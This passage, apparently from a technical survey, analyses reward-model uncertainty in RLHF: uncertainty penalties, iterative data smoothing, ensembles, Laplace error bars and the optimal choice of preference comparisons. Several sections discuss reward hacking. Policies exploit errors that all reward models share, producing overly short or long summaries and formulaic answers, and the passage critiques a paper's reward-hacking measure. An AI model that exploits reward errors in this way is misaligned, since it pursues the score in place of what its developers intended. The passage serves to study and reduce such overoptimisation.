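where the average is over the believed distribution. If that distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, this equals μ − s²/(2τ).

As calculated earlier, a normal error in the reward multiplies a response's odds after training by exp(s²/(2τ²)) on average. Subtracting the penalty s²/(2τ) from the reward divides the odds by exactly that factor.

The penalty is severe when data are sparse. At τ = 0.1, it is 0.02 for a response that judges compared 1,000 times with an equally good reference, and 2.0 for one they compared only ten times. The rarely compared response would need to look good enough to win 88% of its comparisons to match the reference. This makes Rashidinejad and Tian's Type II error, in which training suppresses a good response because there is too little data on it, much more likely.

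One argument against any penalty is that the reward enters the training objective linearly, so a developer who trusted the believed distribution and wanted the highest expected reward would use μ itself. Pessimism makes sense if the distribution may be wrong, or if bad outcomes matter more than good ones. Under a different assumption, Hahami and colleagues obtain μ + s²/(2τ), which rewards uncertainty. They connect the two penalties by setting the adversary's penalty coefficient equal to τ for simplicity, and note that a developer could choose a different value.

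### Stopping after one pass

A single gradient step from equal rewards, as in the earlier example with X, Y and Z, ranks responses by wins minus losses. A response that wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons scores 200, while one that wins all ten of its comparisons scores 10.

Zhu and colleagues offer this as a reason that training for only one or two passes works well. Rarely compared responses stay near zero, so they can't overtake a popular response that usually wins. But, like Z in that example, they also rank above every frequently compared response that loses more often than it wins. And a response that wins 51% of 1,000 comparisons scores 20, above the one with ten straight wins.

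Training for longer has much the same effect as using a wider prior. After a single win, the fitted gap reaches 0.40 at training time t = 0.9, the same as under a standard normal prior, and 1.10 at t = 3.1, the same as after adding half a win and half a loss. Developers can stop when the loss on held-out comparisons begins to rise, but common kinds of response mainly determine when that happens.

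### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues designed iterative data smoothing to make longer training safe. Each vote starts with a label y = 1 for its winner. Every pass through the data then makes two updates:

θ ← θ − α∇L(θ, y)

y ← (1 − β)y + β σ(r_winner − r_loser)

The first update trains the reward model, where y in L is now the probability that the recorded winner is better. The second update moves each label towards the model's prediction. The step sizes α and β control the speed of each update.

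X's single win over Z is one vote in a thousand and barely changes the reward gap, so after the first pass the model still gives X about a 50% chance of beating Z. With β = 0.7, the label drops from 1 to 0.65, then to 0.55 after the next pass, and soon has almost no effect on the gap. By contrast, the 1,000 votes between X and Y may bring their gap close to 1 in the first pass. The labels on X's wins then fall to 0.81 and those on Y's wins to 0.49. Averaged over all the votes, X's labelled chance of winning is still 73%, so the gap stays close to 1. POWER-DL's dynamic labels are based on a similar idea.

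To analyse the method, Zhu and colleagues follow one pair with n comparisons, of which X won a share μ. Their equations simplify to

dd/dt = αn[μy + (1 − μ)(1 − y) − σ(d)]

dy/dt = β[σ(d) − y].

In this analysis, the result still depends on when training stops. If it stops while βt is still small but αnt is already large, the predicted win rate is close to μ. But according to their Theorem 3.3, the only stationary point is d = 0 and y = 1/2, so every gap eventually returns to zero, even a well-measured one. The gap of 1.00 between X and Y would fall to 0.55 at βt = 1 and 0.18 at βt = 3.

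However, the equations use one value of y for all the votes on a pair, while the algorithm updates each vote's label separately. With separate labels and small steps, X's average label and its predicted win rate move towards each other and meet where

n(μ − σ(d)) = (β/α)d.

The most probable gap under a normal prior with variance α/β satisfies the same equation. If α = β, one win again gives a gap of 0.40. The same derivation works for a weighted sum of features and gives a normal prior on the weights. For these simple models, iterative data smoothing is therefore another way of applying a prior, and the ratio of step sizes determines its strength.

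Zhu and colleagues first tested iterative data smoothing in the small simulation where ordinary maximum likelihood had overfitted. Pessimistic maximum likelihood also overfitted, but with iterative data smoothing the loss fell and then levelled off, and the resulting policy found the best response. They ran only one random seed because the results depend heavily on which comparisons are drawn, so the test doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

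They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on prompts and responses from Bai and colleagues' dataset. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the labels and served as the true reward. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes, while the loss under iterative data smoothing continued to fall. When they trained a small policy on the best version of each reward model, the true reward eventually declined with ordinary training but kept rising with iterative data smoothing.

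These experiments used β = 0.7, which changed the labels far too quickly to satisfy the theorem's assumption that βt stays small. Zhu and colleagues also found that returning to the best checkpoint after each pass helped, which is a form of early stopping and may explain part of the gain. They did not vary how often judges compared particular kinds of response, so it is unclear whether the method helped most with those rarely compared.

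### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose disagreement serves as an estimate of uncertainty. Its members can differ in their random seeds, the samples of comparisons they are trained on, or the pretrained models they start from. These choices determine which errors the ensemble can detect.

Ensemble members that differ only in their random seeds may disagree very little, even when the reward estimate is uncertain. If they use the same features and votes, and the loss has a single minimum, they all converge to the same weights. In the humour example, every member would learn a weight of 0.85, so the disagreement would be zero although the standard error is 0.63.

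Training each ensemble member on a random resample of the comparisons brings back much of this uncertainty, but not for a pair with only one vote, because that vote has the same winner in every resample that includes it. Another remedy is to penalise each member for moving away from its own random starting point, so that the members continue to disagree in directions the comparisons don't cover.

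The members also need a common zero point for each prompt, because comparisons determine only reward differences. If two members give the same differences but one scores every response 10 points higher, that meaningless offset looks like a large disagreement. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which centres them on zero.

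Suppose that five members score a response 2, 2, 2, 2 and −1. The combined reward depends very much on the rule:

| Rule | Combined reward |
|---|---|
| Median | 2.0 |
| Mean | 1.4 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.06 |
| Hahami and colleagues' full formula, τ = 0.1 | −0.84 |
| Minimum | −1.0 |
| Mean minus variance/(2τ), τ = 0.1 | −7.6 |

Hahami and colleagues show that their full formula approaches the mean when τ is large and the minimum when τ is small. The variance rule assumes a normal distribution. When that assumption is wrong, as it is here, the rule can produce a reward far below the lowest estimate from any ensemble member. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule as a default for small ensembles, although with five members the typical error in the estimated variance is 71% of the true value.

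Disagreement among ensemble members also can't reveal errors that all members share. If the shared error has a standard deviation of 1 and each member's separate error has one of 0.3, the members will appear to be accurate to about 0.3 while their average is off by about 1. Adding members doesn't reduce the shared error.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much of the error comes from the pretrained model. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each size, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed. They fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On held-out data like the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

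Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed much more about the responses they ranked highest. On summaries and helpfulness, two such models picked different best responses out of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same run tended to overrate the same responses, while models from other runs gave those responses significantly lower scores. This gap did not disappear in larger models.

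Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run, and both worked better than individual models. But policies still exploited errors that all the members shared. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality, and assistants overused formulaic answers. All the members had learned from the same comparisons, so different pretraining could not prevent errors caused by patterns in those data.

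Few developers can afford to pretrain a large model several times. It is more practical to build every member of an ensemble on the same pretrained model, but members built this way are more likely to make the same errors.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation gives error bars for a single reward model. It finds the most probable weights under a normal prior, then measures how sharply the log-probability falls around them. This curvature is a matrix H, equal to the Fisher information matrix with the prior's contribution λ added to each diagonal entry. If two responses' feature vectors differ by v, the standard error of their reward difference is √(vᵀH⁻¹v).

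With a standard normal prior on the humour weight, the estimated reward of the response five units funnier is 2.9 higher than that of an ordinary response, and the standard error is 2.8. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2.5 to 8.3, so the reward model's output would now show that the funnier response might easily be worse.

The approximation is accurate for a single vote if the prior is informative, but a very wide prior, which may seem the most neutral choice, makes it worse. After one win under a standard normal prior, it gives a standard deviation of 0.90, compared with an exact value of 0.91. With a prior standard deviation of 10, it puts the gap at 3.4 with a standard deviation of 4.9, while the exact distribution has a mean of 7.9 and a standard deviation of 6.2. One vote rules out large negative gaps but hardly limits positive ones, so the exact distribution is skewed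 and a symmetric curve around its peak fits it poorly.

For large models, developers usually apply the method only to the final layer. This treats the features as known, so the method can't detect errors in them. If the pretrained model represents a careful answer and a merely confident one in the same way, both get the same reward and the same error bar.

### RewardUQ's comparison

Researchers at ETH Zurich compared four ways of estimating reward uncertainty in *RewardUQ* (2026):

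- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, which are compact sets of changes to the language model's layers
- a DPO-trained policy whose implicit reward they calculated 20 times, each time switching off a random part of the final features
- a linear layer with a Laplace approximation, on top of a frozen language model.

They trained these on three preference datasets with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested them on RewardBench. Some versions started from general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and others from Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, which had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA and DPO versions stopped at 4 billion parameters because of the compute they required.

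To measure the error bars, the researchers counted a prediction as confident if the two responses' reward intervals did not overlap. Let T and F be the shares of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF the shares that were both confident and correct or confident and incorrect. Their ranking score is

CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T).

For example, a reward model might get 80 of 100 pairs right and be confident about 40 of those and four of its 20 mistakes. Its score would be 0.48 − 0.11 = 0.37. They also measured calibration, meaning how closely predicted win rates match observed ones.

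The linear layer with a Laplace approximation had the highest ranking score in most settings, but on UltraFeedback the ensemble of small networks did better. The size of the language model and its starting point had the largest effect. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence.

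Calibration was similar across methods. For the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models trained on UltraFeedback, predicted win rates were off by less than 0.1 on average, and the upper and lower limits by less than 0.01. But the error in the limits counts only cases where the observed win rate falls outside them, so limits of 0% and 100% would have zero error. This error also rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks at 32 billion parameters.

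Starting from a Skywork model improves the features, but it also introduces errors that these methods can't detect, because the error bars of a new final layer reflect the new comparisons and not the 26 million that shaped the features. The Laplace version also calculates uncertainty from each response's own features instead of the difference between two responses. As a result, features of the prompt, which would cancel in a comparison, widen both error bars. Zhu and colleagues introduced a reference response to avoid this problem.

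Because the tests average over all RewardBench pairs, they don't show whether the error bars are wide enough for rarely compared kinds of response. The researchers also didn't train any policies on the resulting rewards, so a method that scores well on these tests could still fail to prevent overoptimisation.

### Pessimism's Paradox

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that cautious training can make later reward hacking worse. Caution here means keeping the policy close to its starting point rather than subtracting a penalty from uncertain rewards. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with DPO at three strengths of this constraint, then continued training each version on the average reward from an ensemble of three smaller models. They measured true performance by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

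| Strength of the constraint | Damage score | Average disagreement in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The damage score divides the ensemble's reward and true accuracy by their starting values, then adds up how far the reward rose above accuracy during training. Both the score and disagreement within the ensemble increased with the constraint. But with only three versions, the scores would fall in this order by chance one time in six, so the reported significance below 0.05 can't be right.

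The score is also hard to interpret. The gap between reward and accuracy was negative for most of training, which by the paper's definition is the opposite of reward hacking, and the score ignores negative gaps. For the weakest constraint, the gap fell as low as −3 million, perhaps because one of the starting values was close to zero.

Sahoo and colleagues attribute the damage to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, arguing that a stronger constraint lowers the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is. But entropy was almost the same in all three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the derivation in their appendix implies that a stronger constraint raises it. The versions with a stronger constraint in the first stage of training also had a stronger one in the second, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the constraint in each stage.

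It is still reasonable to warn, as Sahoo and colleagues do, that a policy near its starting point may not be safe to optimise further. Rashidinejad and Tian's examples support this warning better, because in them the harmful policy moves less from its starting point than the best one does. Sahoo and colleagues could have used their ensemble to penalise uncertain rewards, but they trained on its average and used the disagreement between its members only for analysis.

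## Choosing the comparisons before labelling begins

Priors and error bars help developers get more from comparisons they already have. A developer who has not yet paid for labels can do better by choosing which pairs judges will see. In a fixed design, the developer chooses all the pairs before the first vote. This suits large labelling projects because annotators can work in parallel and nobody has to refit the reward model between votes.

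### Forty-five comparisons, three ways

Suppose ten responses are equally good and the budget is 45 comparisons. Judges could compare every pair once. They could instead compare one reference response with each of the other nine five times, which makes the comparison graph a star. Or they could arrange the responses in a chain and compare each neighbouring pair five times.

| Design | Standard error, compared pairs | Largest standard error | Average variance, all pairs | Spanning trees | Spectral gap |
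|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair once | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 100 million | 2.5 |
| Star | 0.89 | 1.26 | 1.44 | 2 million | 1.25 |
| Chain | 0.89 | 2.68 | 2.93 | 2 million | 0.12 |

The pairs that judges compare have the same standard error in all three designs. This follows from Foster's theorem on resistor networks. For m equally good responses and N votes, the variance of the estimated gap, averaged over the votes, is 4(m − 1)/N in any connected design, which is 0.8 here. The designs differ only in how much larger the errors are for pairs that judges don't compare.

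The last three columns of the table correspond to the standard criteria for an optimal design, which Osting, Brune and Osher (2012), in *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs*, translate into properties of the comparison graph:

- A-optimality minimises the average variance over all pairs, which is the average effective resistance.
- D-optimality maximises the determinant of the information matrix (leaving out its zero eigenvalue), which makes the joint confidence region as small as possible. For equal responses, this means maximising the number of spanning trees, the sets of m − 1 comparisons that connect all the responses.
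- E-optimality maximises the spectral gap, so it reduces the error in the most poorly measured direction.

Comparing every pair scores best on all three criteria, but they rank the other designs differently. The star and the chain are equal under D-optimality because each has 5⁹ spanning trees, although the chain's largest standard error is more than twice the star's. If a policy will choose among all ten responses, average resistance is a better criterion.

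A design can perform almost as well as the best design without including every pair. If labellers compare each response with only three others, three times each, in a well-chosen pattern called the Petersen graph, the average variance is 0.98 and the largest standard error is 1.03.

### Adding comparisons where the graph is weakest

Finding the whole-number design with the largest spectral gap is computationally intractable for large graphs, so Osting and colleagues add comparisons one at a time. At each step, they calculate the shift in scores that the data constrain least, then add a comparison between the two items whose scores that shift moves furthest apart.

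One test of this method used Yahoo film ratings, which yielded 8.3 million comparisons among 2,367 films. Adding 832 well-chosen comparisons, 0.01% of the total, would raise the spectral gap from 154 to 333, while adding the same number of random comparisons would leave it at 154. Most of the gain came from linking two parts of the graph that had few comparisons between them.

The 2011–12 US college football season had a similar weakness, because the 246 teams played mostly within their own conferences. The spectral gap was 0.70, compared with 2.89 for random schedules of about the same size and 6.63 for a nearly optimal one. The nearly optimal schedule would have improved the average variance by only 18%, and by the D-criterion the real schedule was slightly better than a random one. A large gain in the spectral gap can therefore mean that a few comparisons between groups become much more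 accurate while the accuracy of most others hardly changes.

Osting and colleagues also simulated results for 119 of the teams, then doubled the number of games. Well-chosen extra games reduced the total error in the ratings by 34%, and random ones by 23%. These calculations treat each result as a numerical score difference with the same amount of noise, so the information in a game doesn't depend on who is playing, whereas the information in a vote does depend on which options are compared.

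### Close pairs and distant pairs

The Fisher information of a vote falls from 0.25 for an even match to 0.01 when one response would win 99% of the time, so judges must cast 25 times as many votes on the uneven pair for the same precision. But comparing only responses of similar quality produces long chains of comparisons, in which errors accumulate.

Suppose X would beat Z 99% of the time, a reward gap of 4.6, and we have 100 votes to measure that gap. If judges compare the two directly, the standard error is 1.00, and in 37% of datasets Z never wins, so the estimate is infinite. If half the votes compare X with a response midway between X and Z, and the other half compare that response with Z, the standard error falls to 0.69. The chance that all the votes in either comparison go the same way is below 2%. With two evenly spaced intermediates, the standard error rises to 0.78. Using one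 intermediate lowers the standard error when the direct gap exceeds about 3.3, where the better response wins 96.5% of the time.

The indirect estimate relies on the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that odds multiply along the chain. A few direct votes on distant pairs are therefore worth collecting, even though each provides little information, because they can reveal that the model is wrong.

A design is D-optimal if p(1 − p) times the effective resistance is at most (m − 1)/N for every possible pair. Suppose there are many responses with evenly spaced rewards, and votes are split equally among pairs of neighbours, forming a chain. This design is D-optimal if a vote between responses two steps apart carries at most half as much information as a vote between neighbours, which happens once the spacing reaches 1.06 and the better neighbour wins 74% of the time. Below that spacing, some votes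 should go to more distant pairs, and when all responses are equal, every pair should get the same number. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) proves that a D-optimal design with the fewest possible pairs, m − 1, always forms a chain.

Choosing comparisons in advance is difficult because the best design depends on the rewards it is meant to measure. The preprint of Graßhoff and Schwabe's *Optimal design for the Bradley–Terry paired comparison model* (2008) shows that the structure of the best design changes substantially with the rewards. It proposes maximin efficient designs, which perform as well as possible under the least favourable rewards.

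Suppose three responses have rewards spaced 2 apart. The D-optimal design divides the votes between the two neighbouring pairs. Comparing all three pairs equally requires 30% more votes for the same precision, as measured by the determinant. A developer who guesses the order wrongly, and compares the best response with the worst and the worst with the middle one, needs 2.4 times as many votes as the D-optimal design. Without a good guess about the rewards, comparing all pairs equally is safer.

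### Optimal designs for reward models

Language data have too many responses for a design that treats each one separately, so the aim becomes to measure the weights of shared features. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, start from a pool of prompts with several responses each and choose T pairs for labelling, always within a prompt. If π(b) is the share of votes for pairs with feature difference b, the design minimises

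g(π) = max over b of bᵀ V(π)⁻¹ b, where V(π) = Σ π(b) b bᵀ.

Apart from the factor p(1 − p), g is the largest variance for any pair in the pool. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem shows that the design with the smallest g also maximises the determinant of V, and that the smallest g equals d, the number of independent features.

In the earlier example, 990 pairs differed by one unit of length and ten by one unit of humour, which gives g = 100. Dividing the pairs equally between length and humour reduces g to 2, the minimum for two features, and gives both weights a standard error of 0.09. A richer pool could provide pairs that differ in both features, with the longer response funnier in half of them and less funny in the other half. Every vote would then carry information about both weights, and both standard errors would be 0.06. For a response five units funnier than usual, the standard error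 of the reward would fall from 3.2 in the earlier example to 0.32, with the same 1,000 votes.

Scheid and colleagues prove a bound on how far the response selected by the fitted reward can fall short of the best response in the pool, for any prompt. With their design, this worst-case shortfall is at most of order d/√T, up to logarithmic factors, if T is at least d² and the feature vectors and the weight vector have length at most 1. When d is at least 16, no other choice of T pairs can guarantee a shortfall below e⁻⁵d/(4√T).

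The two bounds have the same form, but their constants differ by a factor of about 18,000. The assumptions already limit the shortfall to at most 2, and with LLaMA's 4,096 features, the upper bound on the average shortfall falls below that limit only after about 70 billion comparisons. The theorem is therefore a reason to consider the selection rule, but it doesn't help a developer decide how many labels to buy. The paper contains no experiments.

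Scheid and colleagues leave p(1 − p) out of the design because it depends on the unknown weights. The omission matters little under their assumptions, because no reward gap exceeds 2, which keeps p(1 − p) between 0.10 and 0.25, but real reward gaps can be much larger. Liu and colleagues include p(1 − p) in their survey, so a pair scores highly if its features differ a lot and its outcome is uncertain. They caution that such designs rely on a local approximation to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good this approximation is for deep networks.

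The method also needs the whole pool in advance. Scheid and colleagues show that if prompts arrive one at a time in an unfavourable order, no method can guarantee that its shortfall will approach zero. A later prompt may depend on a feature that did not differ within any pair available earlier.

### Ranking several responses at once

Judges can also rank several responses to the same prompt. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) extends the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem from single feature vectors to lists of responses, so that a developer can choose which lists judges should rate or rank.

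A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise results, but they are not independent. If a judge ranks A above B and B above C, A must also be above C, whereas separate votes on the three pairs could form a cycle.

To measure the overlap, suppose the judge picks the best response with probability proportional to e^reward, then picks the best of those remaining in the same way, and so on. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) gives the Fisher information for one such pick. When K responses have equal reward, a pick among them is equivalent to adding a conductance of 1/K² between every pair. Summed over all the picks, a full ranking is worth 2(K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K) independent votes.

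| Responses shown | Pairs in the ranking | Worth of a full ranking, in independent votes | Worth of picking only the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 1.8 |

Ranking nine responses is still efficient if the judge spends most of the time reading. It yields about 1.4 votes' worth of information per response read, compared with 0.5 for a single pair. Asking only for the best of the nine loses most of that information.

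The error bars are wrong, however, if the developer fits the Bradley–Terry model to the 36 pairs as though they were separate votes. For K equally good responses, the true variance is (K + 1)/3 times the calculated one. With nine responses, the standard errors are too small by a factor of 1.8, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true gap only 72% of the time. A ranking also has one response with no losses and one with no wins, so by Ford's condition a single ranking never gives finite rewards without a prior or shared features.

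Schacht and colleagues use their formula to select the sets of images shown to a user whose taste is unknown. Because the probability that the user picks each image depends on that taste, they replace each probability with 1/K. Their method needed fewer choices than random selection to learn users' preferred styles.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Comparing responses to different prompts would link the prompts' closed pools. Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry model allows this, and that such comparisons also give more accurate labels. Responses to different prompts usually differ more in quality, and judges make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. Their theorem assumes that the rewards for every prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution of the same shape.

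Suppose the rewards for responses to each prompt are normally distributed with a variance of 1. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry curve then chooses the response with the higher reward 67.5% of the time. If the average reward also varies between prompts with a variance of 1, comparing responses to different prompts raises this to 72.5%.

More accurate labels are not necessarily more informative. The larger gaps lower the average p(1 − p) from 0.18 to 0.15, so each vote gives less information about the gap between the two responses. But the responses also differ more in their features. If the reward depends on one feature with a weight of 1, the average information about that weight is the average of p(1 − p)z², where z is the difference in the feature. This average rises from 0.20 to 0.24. Comparing across prompts can therefore help a reward model with shared features, even though it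 is a poor way to measure any one gap.

Sun and colleagues tested the idea with 40,000 comparisons in each condition, using the two datasets and six language models from their earlier experiments. Reward models trained on comparisons across prompts generally selected better responses from 500 candidates than those trained on comparisons within prompts. The gain depended on how similar the responses to a prompt were. When each within-prompt pair consisted of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, training on those pairs often produced a reward model that was no help, and comparing across prompts improved the results substantially. When each pair consisted of the best and worst of the ten, comparing across prompts had little room for improvement but did no obvious harm.

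Pairs drawn at random had gaps about as small as those of the middle-ranked pairs, so the less favourable case for ordinary labelling may be common. But a reward model supplied the labels in all these experiments. It can score a poem and a tax answer on one numerical scale, whereas people may disagree about what the comparison means or prefer one subject. If most judges like poems, a reward model trained on their labels learns to score poems highly, which doesn't help it choose between two tax answers. An experiment with human judges would have to test whether the extra information outweighs this bias.

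### When better connectivity does not help

In Pukdee and colleagues' synthetic experiment, better connectivity improved accuracy only when the true rewards were far enough apart. They varied the gaps by multiplying the true rewards by different constants. For each constant, they compared drawing the losing responses uniformly with drawing them to maximise connectivity, adjusting the winners to keep the true rewards the same.

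The optimised design had higher connectivity every time, but it did not always improve accuracy, because small reward gaps take many more votes to detect. If two responses differ in reward by 2, it takes about ten direct votes to put the estimated gap two standard errors from zero, compared with 1,600 if they differ by 0.1. When each pair gets only a handful of votes, a design that needs a third fewer could be enough to show which response is better if the gap is 2, but it hardly helps if the gap is 0.1. The accuracy measure also counts a mistake the same at either gap, although choosing the worse response loses 20 times as much reward when the gap is 2.

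In another test, Pukdee and colleagues kept the order of the 16 responses but spaced their rewards evenly. The reward model then ranked the responses more accurately, especially when there were few comparisons, and most of the improvement came from pairs whose rewards had been close. Developers can't choose the true rewards in real projects, though they can choose more varied responses. Pukdee and colleagues still list practical ways of raising connectivity as an open problem, partly because their own design requires knowing the true rewards.

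### Repeat votes or new pairs

A developer with a fixed budget could buy three votes on each pair or one vote on three times as many pairs. For a fixed set of responses, spreading the votes is usually better. In the example with ten responses, 45 single votes give an average variance of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for three votes on each of 15 pairs. Osting and colleagues' method also spread the votes when applied to films, choosing only four pairs more than once.

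The advantage can be larger for a reward model, because features never describe a response completely. Suppose the reward gap in a pair is the part that the features predict plus a leftover part with variance s². Repeat votes on the pair all contain the same leftover part. If judges vote k times on each pair and cast n votes in total, the variance of a feature's estimated weight is roughly proportional to

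(4 + ks²)/n.

The 4 is the noise of a single vote between similar responses. With s = 1, three votes per pair give a variance 40% higher than single votes. But preparing pairs also costs money, and at this value of s, a second vote on each pair is better value only if preparing a new pair costs more than half as much as a vote. Language models write responses cheaply, so single votes should usually be the better choice for training data.

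Choosing the width of a prior still requires some repeated votes. Two votes on each of 1,000 pairs would be enough to estimate the judges' agreement rate to within about three percentage points. Different people should cast the two votes, because a language model's repeated answers may not be independent. Repetition also makes sense for test data, because the majority of several votes is a more reliable label than a single vote.

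A direct test on language data would be to train two reward models on the same number of human votes, one with repeated comparisons and one without, and then check their scores for rare kinds of response against new judgements.

### Measures a developer can take

The measures that follow from this theory have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Add comparisons between weakly linked groups | Tested by Osting and colleagues on simulated football results |
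| Compare across prompts when responses to each prompt are similar | Tested by Sun and colleagues, with a reward model as the judge |
| Compare responses with a shared reference | Tested in simulated rankings |
| Set a minimum count for each kind of response | Theory for rankings and linear rewards |
| Vary features independently | Theory for linear rewards |
| Buy repeat votes for a small share of pairs | Calculation only |

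A minimum count can make the estimate for a rarely compared feature much more precise with little loss elsewhere. In the example with 990 pairs on length and ten on humour, raising the humour pairs to 100 within the same budget reduces the standard error of the humour weight from 0.63 to 0.20, while that of the length weight rises only from 0.064 to 0.067. For plain rankings, Han and colleagues' theorem on minimum probabilities also supports setting a minimum. But the developer has to name the kinds of response in advance, and a policy may later produce one that nobody listed. Reserving some votes for randomly chosen pairs partly protects against this, provided the pool already contains such responses.

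A shared reference is useful when a prompt has several responses and the budget is too small to compare them all with each other. The starting policy's usual response is a natural choice, since later training also measures change from that policy. But the reference should have middling quality. If it is worse than the other responses by 3 log-odds units, each vote provides only 0.045 units of information, and judges need 5.5 times as many votes for the same precision as with an equally good reference. If every response is compared only with the reference, the comparisons contain no cycles, and the data fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly whether or not the model is right. Some of the votes should therefore go to pairs that leave the reference out.

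## Choosing the next comparison from the results so far

An adaptive design chooses comparisons using reward estimates from the votes already collected, instead of the guess that a fixed design relies on. The developer fits a reward model to a first batch of comparisons, uses it to rate how useful a label would be for each pair in an unlabelled pool, sends the pairs rated highest to judges, and refits the model with their votes included. The developer keeps selecting pairs and refitting until the budget runs out. Machine learning researchers call this active learning.

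Swiss pairing in chess tournaments is a simple way to choose comparisons from earlier results. The first round is random, and in each later round players meet opponents with the same or nearly the same number of points. Most games are then between players of similar strength, so each result has high Fisher information, and nobody has to calculate ratings between rounds. With 1,024 players and no draws, ten rounds always leave exactly one unbeaten player, even if all the players are equally good. They also leave one player without a win, so by Ford's condition a Bradley–Terry fit to such a tournament never has finite estimates.

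### Which pairs look useful

Selection rules use different measures of how useful a comparison is. In the earlier example, 990 pairs differed by one unit of length and ten by one unit of humour. Suppose the fitted length weight is 0, and the fitted humour weight is 0.85 because seven of the ten votes went to the funnier response. The next label could go to another pair of either kind.

| Rule | Length pair | Humour pair | Choice |
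|---|---|---|---|
| Small margin: predicted win probability closest to 50% | 50% | 70% | Length |
| Large margin: biggest estimated reward gap | 0 | 0.85 | Humour |
| Posterior variance of the reward gap | 0.004 | 0.48 | Humour |
| Fisher information: growth in the determinant | 0.1% | 10% | Humour |

The small-margin rule, also called entropy sampling, considers only how close the two responses' estimated rewards are, so it selects a 991st comparison of length. *RewardUQ* points out that a small margin indicates uncertainty about which response judges will prefer, not uncertainty about the rewards themselves. If judges are divided on a pair, its margin stays small no matter how many votes they cast.

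The large-margin rule selected humour here only because the estimate happened to be large. If the ten votes had split evenly, both gaps would be 0 and the rule would not favour either comparison, even though there would be just as little data about humour.

Choosing the pair with the highest posterior variance favours features that few comparisons have covered, but it doesn't account for how predictable the vote is. Doubling a pair's difference in humour quadruples the variance, so this rule favours the most extreme pair in the pool even if the outcome is almost certain.

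The Fisher information rule accounts for both the uncertainty in a comparison's outcome and the uncertainty in the pair's reward gap. Adding a pair multiplies the determinant of the information matrix by 1 + p(1 − p) times the variance of the reward gap, where p is the predicted probability that the first response wins. At a humour weight of 0.85, the responses in the most informative humour pair differ by 2.8 units of humour, and the funnier one has a 92% predicted probability of winning. The choice of pair depends on the estimated weight, which is inaccurate at the start.

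Ensemble disagreement can also help distinguish a lack of data from a close call. Suppose one reward model gives a response a 10% chance of winning a comparison and another gives it 90%, while both predict 50% for a second comparison. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so the small-margin rule rates the pairs equally. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) calculates how much a label would reduce uncertainty about which model is right, which is 0.53 bits for the first pair and zero for the second. The rule works only if the models disagree where data are sparse, and models that differ only in their random seeds may not.

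### Active reward modelling

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply the D-optimal rule to a neural reward model. They treat the outputs of the network's last hidden layer as fixed features and choose the pairs that maximize the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which they compute from the current model's predicted win probabilities. After the judges vote, they retrain the whole network, so the features change from round to round. One version of the rule uses only the information from the new batch. A "past-aware" version adds the information from earlier batches, which makes it less likely to choose comparisons of features that the data already cover.

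Finding the best batch exactly would mean checking an enormous number of combinations. Shen and colleagues instead calculate, for each pair, how much the determinant for the whole pool would fall if that pair had slightly less weight, then select the pairs with the largest effect. This is fast, but two near-copies of an unusual pair get almost the same score, so the rule may select both.

They tested eight selection methods on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data, with embeddings from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. In each round, the method chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs for labelling from 20,000 candidates, which came from 500 prompts. An existing reward model labelled the chosen pairs. The new reward models then ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and the researchers checked both the ranking and the quality of the top response.

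The two D-optimal rules performed best and varied least between random seeds. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining improved their performance further. Shen and colleagues present these results as learning curves and do not state how many labels the rules saved overall.

Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts improved every method, and the small-margin rule improved most. One likely reason is that two responses to the same prompt with similar rewards often have similar features, so the model learns little from comparing them. Responses to different prompts can have very different features even when their rewards are similar.

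These experiments support choosing pairs by their features as well as by their predicted closeness. They are weaker evidence about rare kinds of response, because the scores average over ordinary ones. The last layer in the main experiments also had only 64 units. If those units don't represent a feature, the rule can't detect that judges have never compared it.

### Choosing the annotator as well

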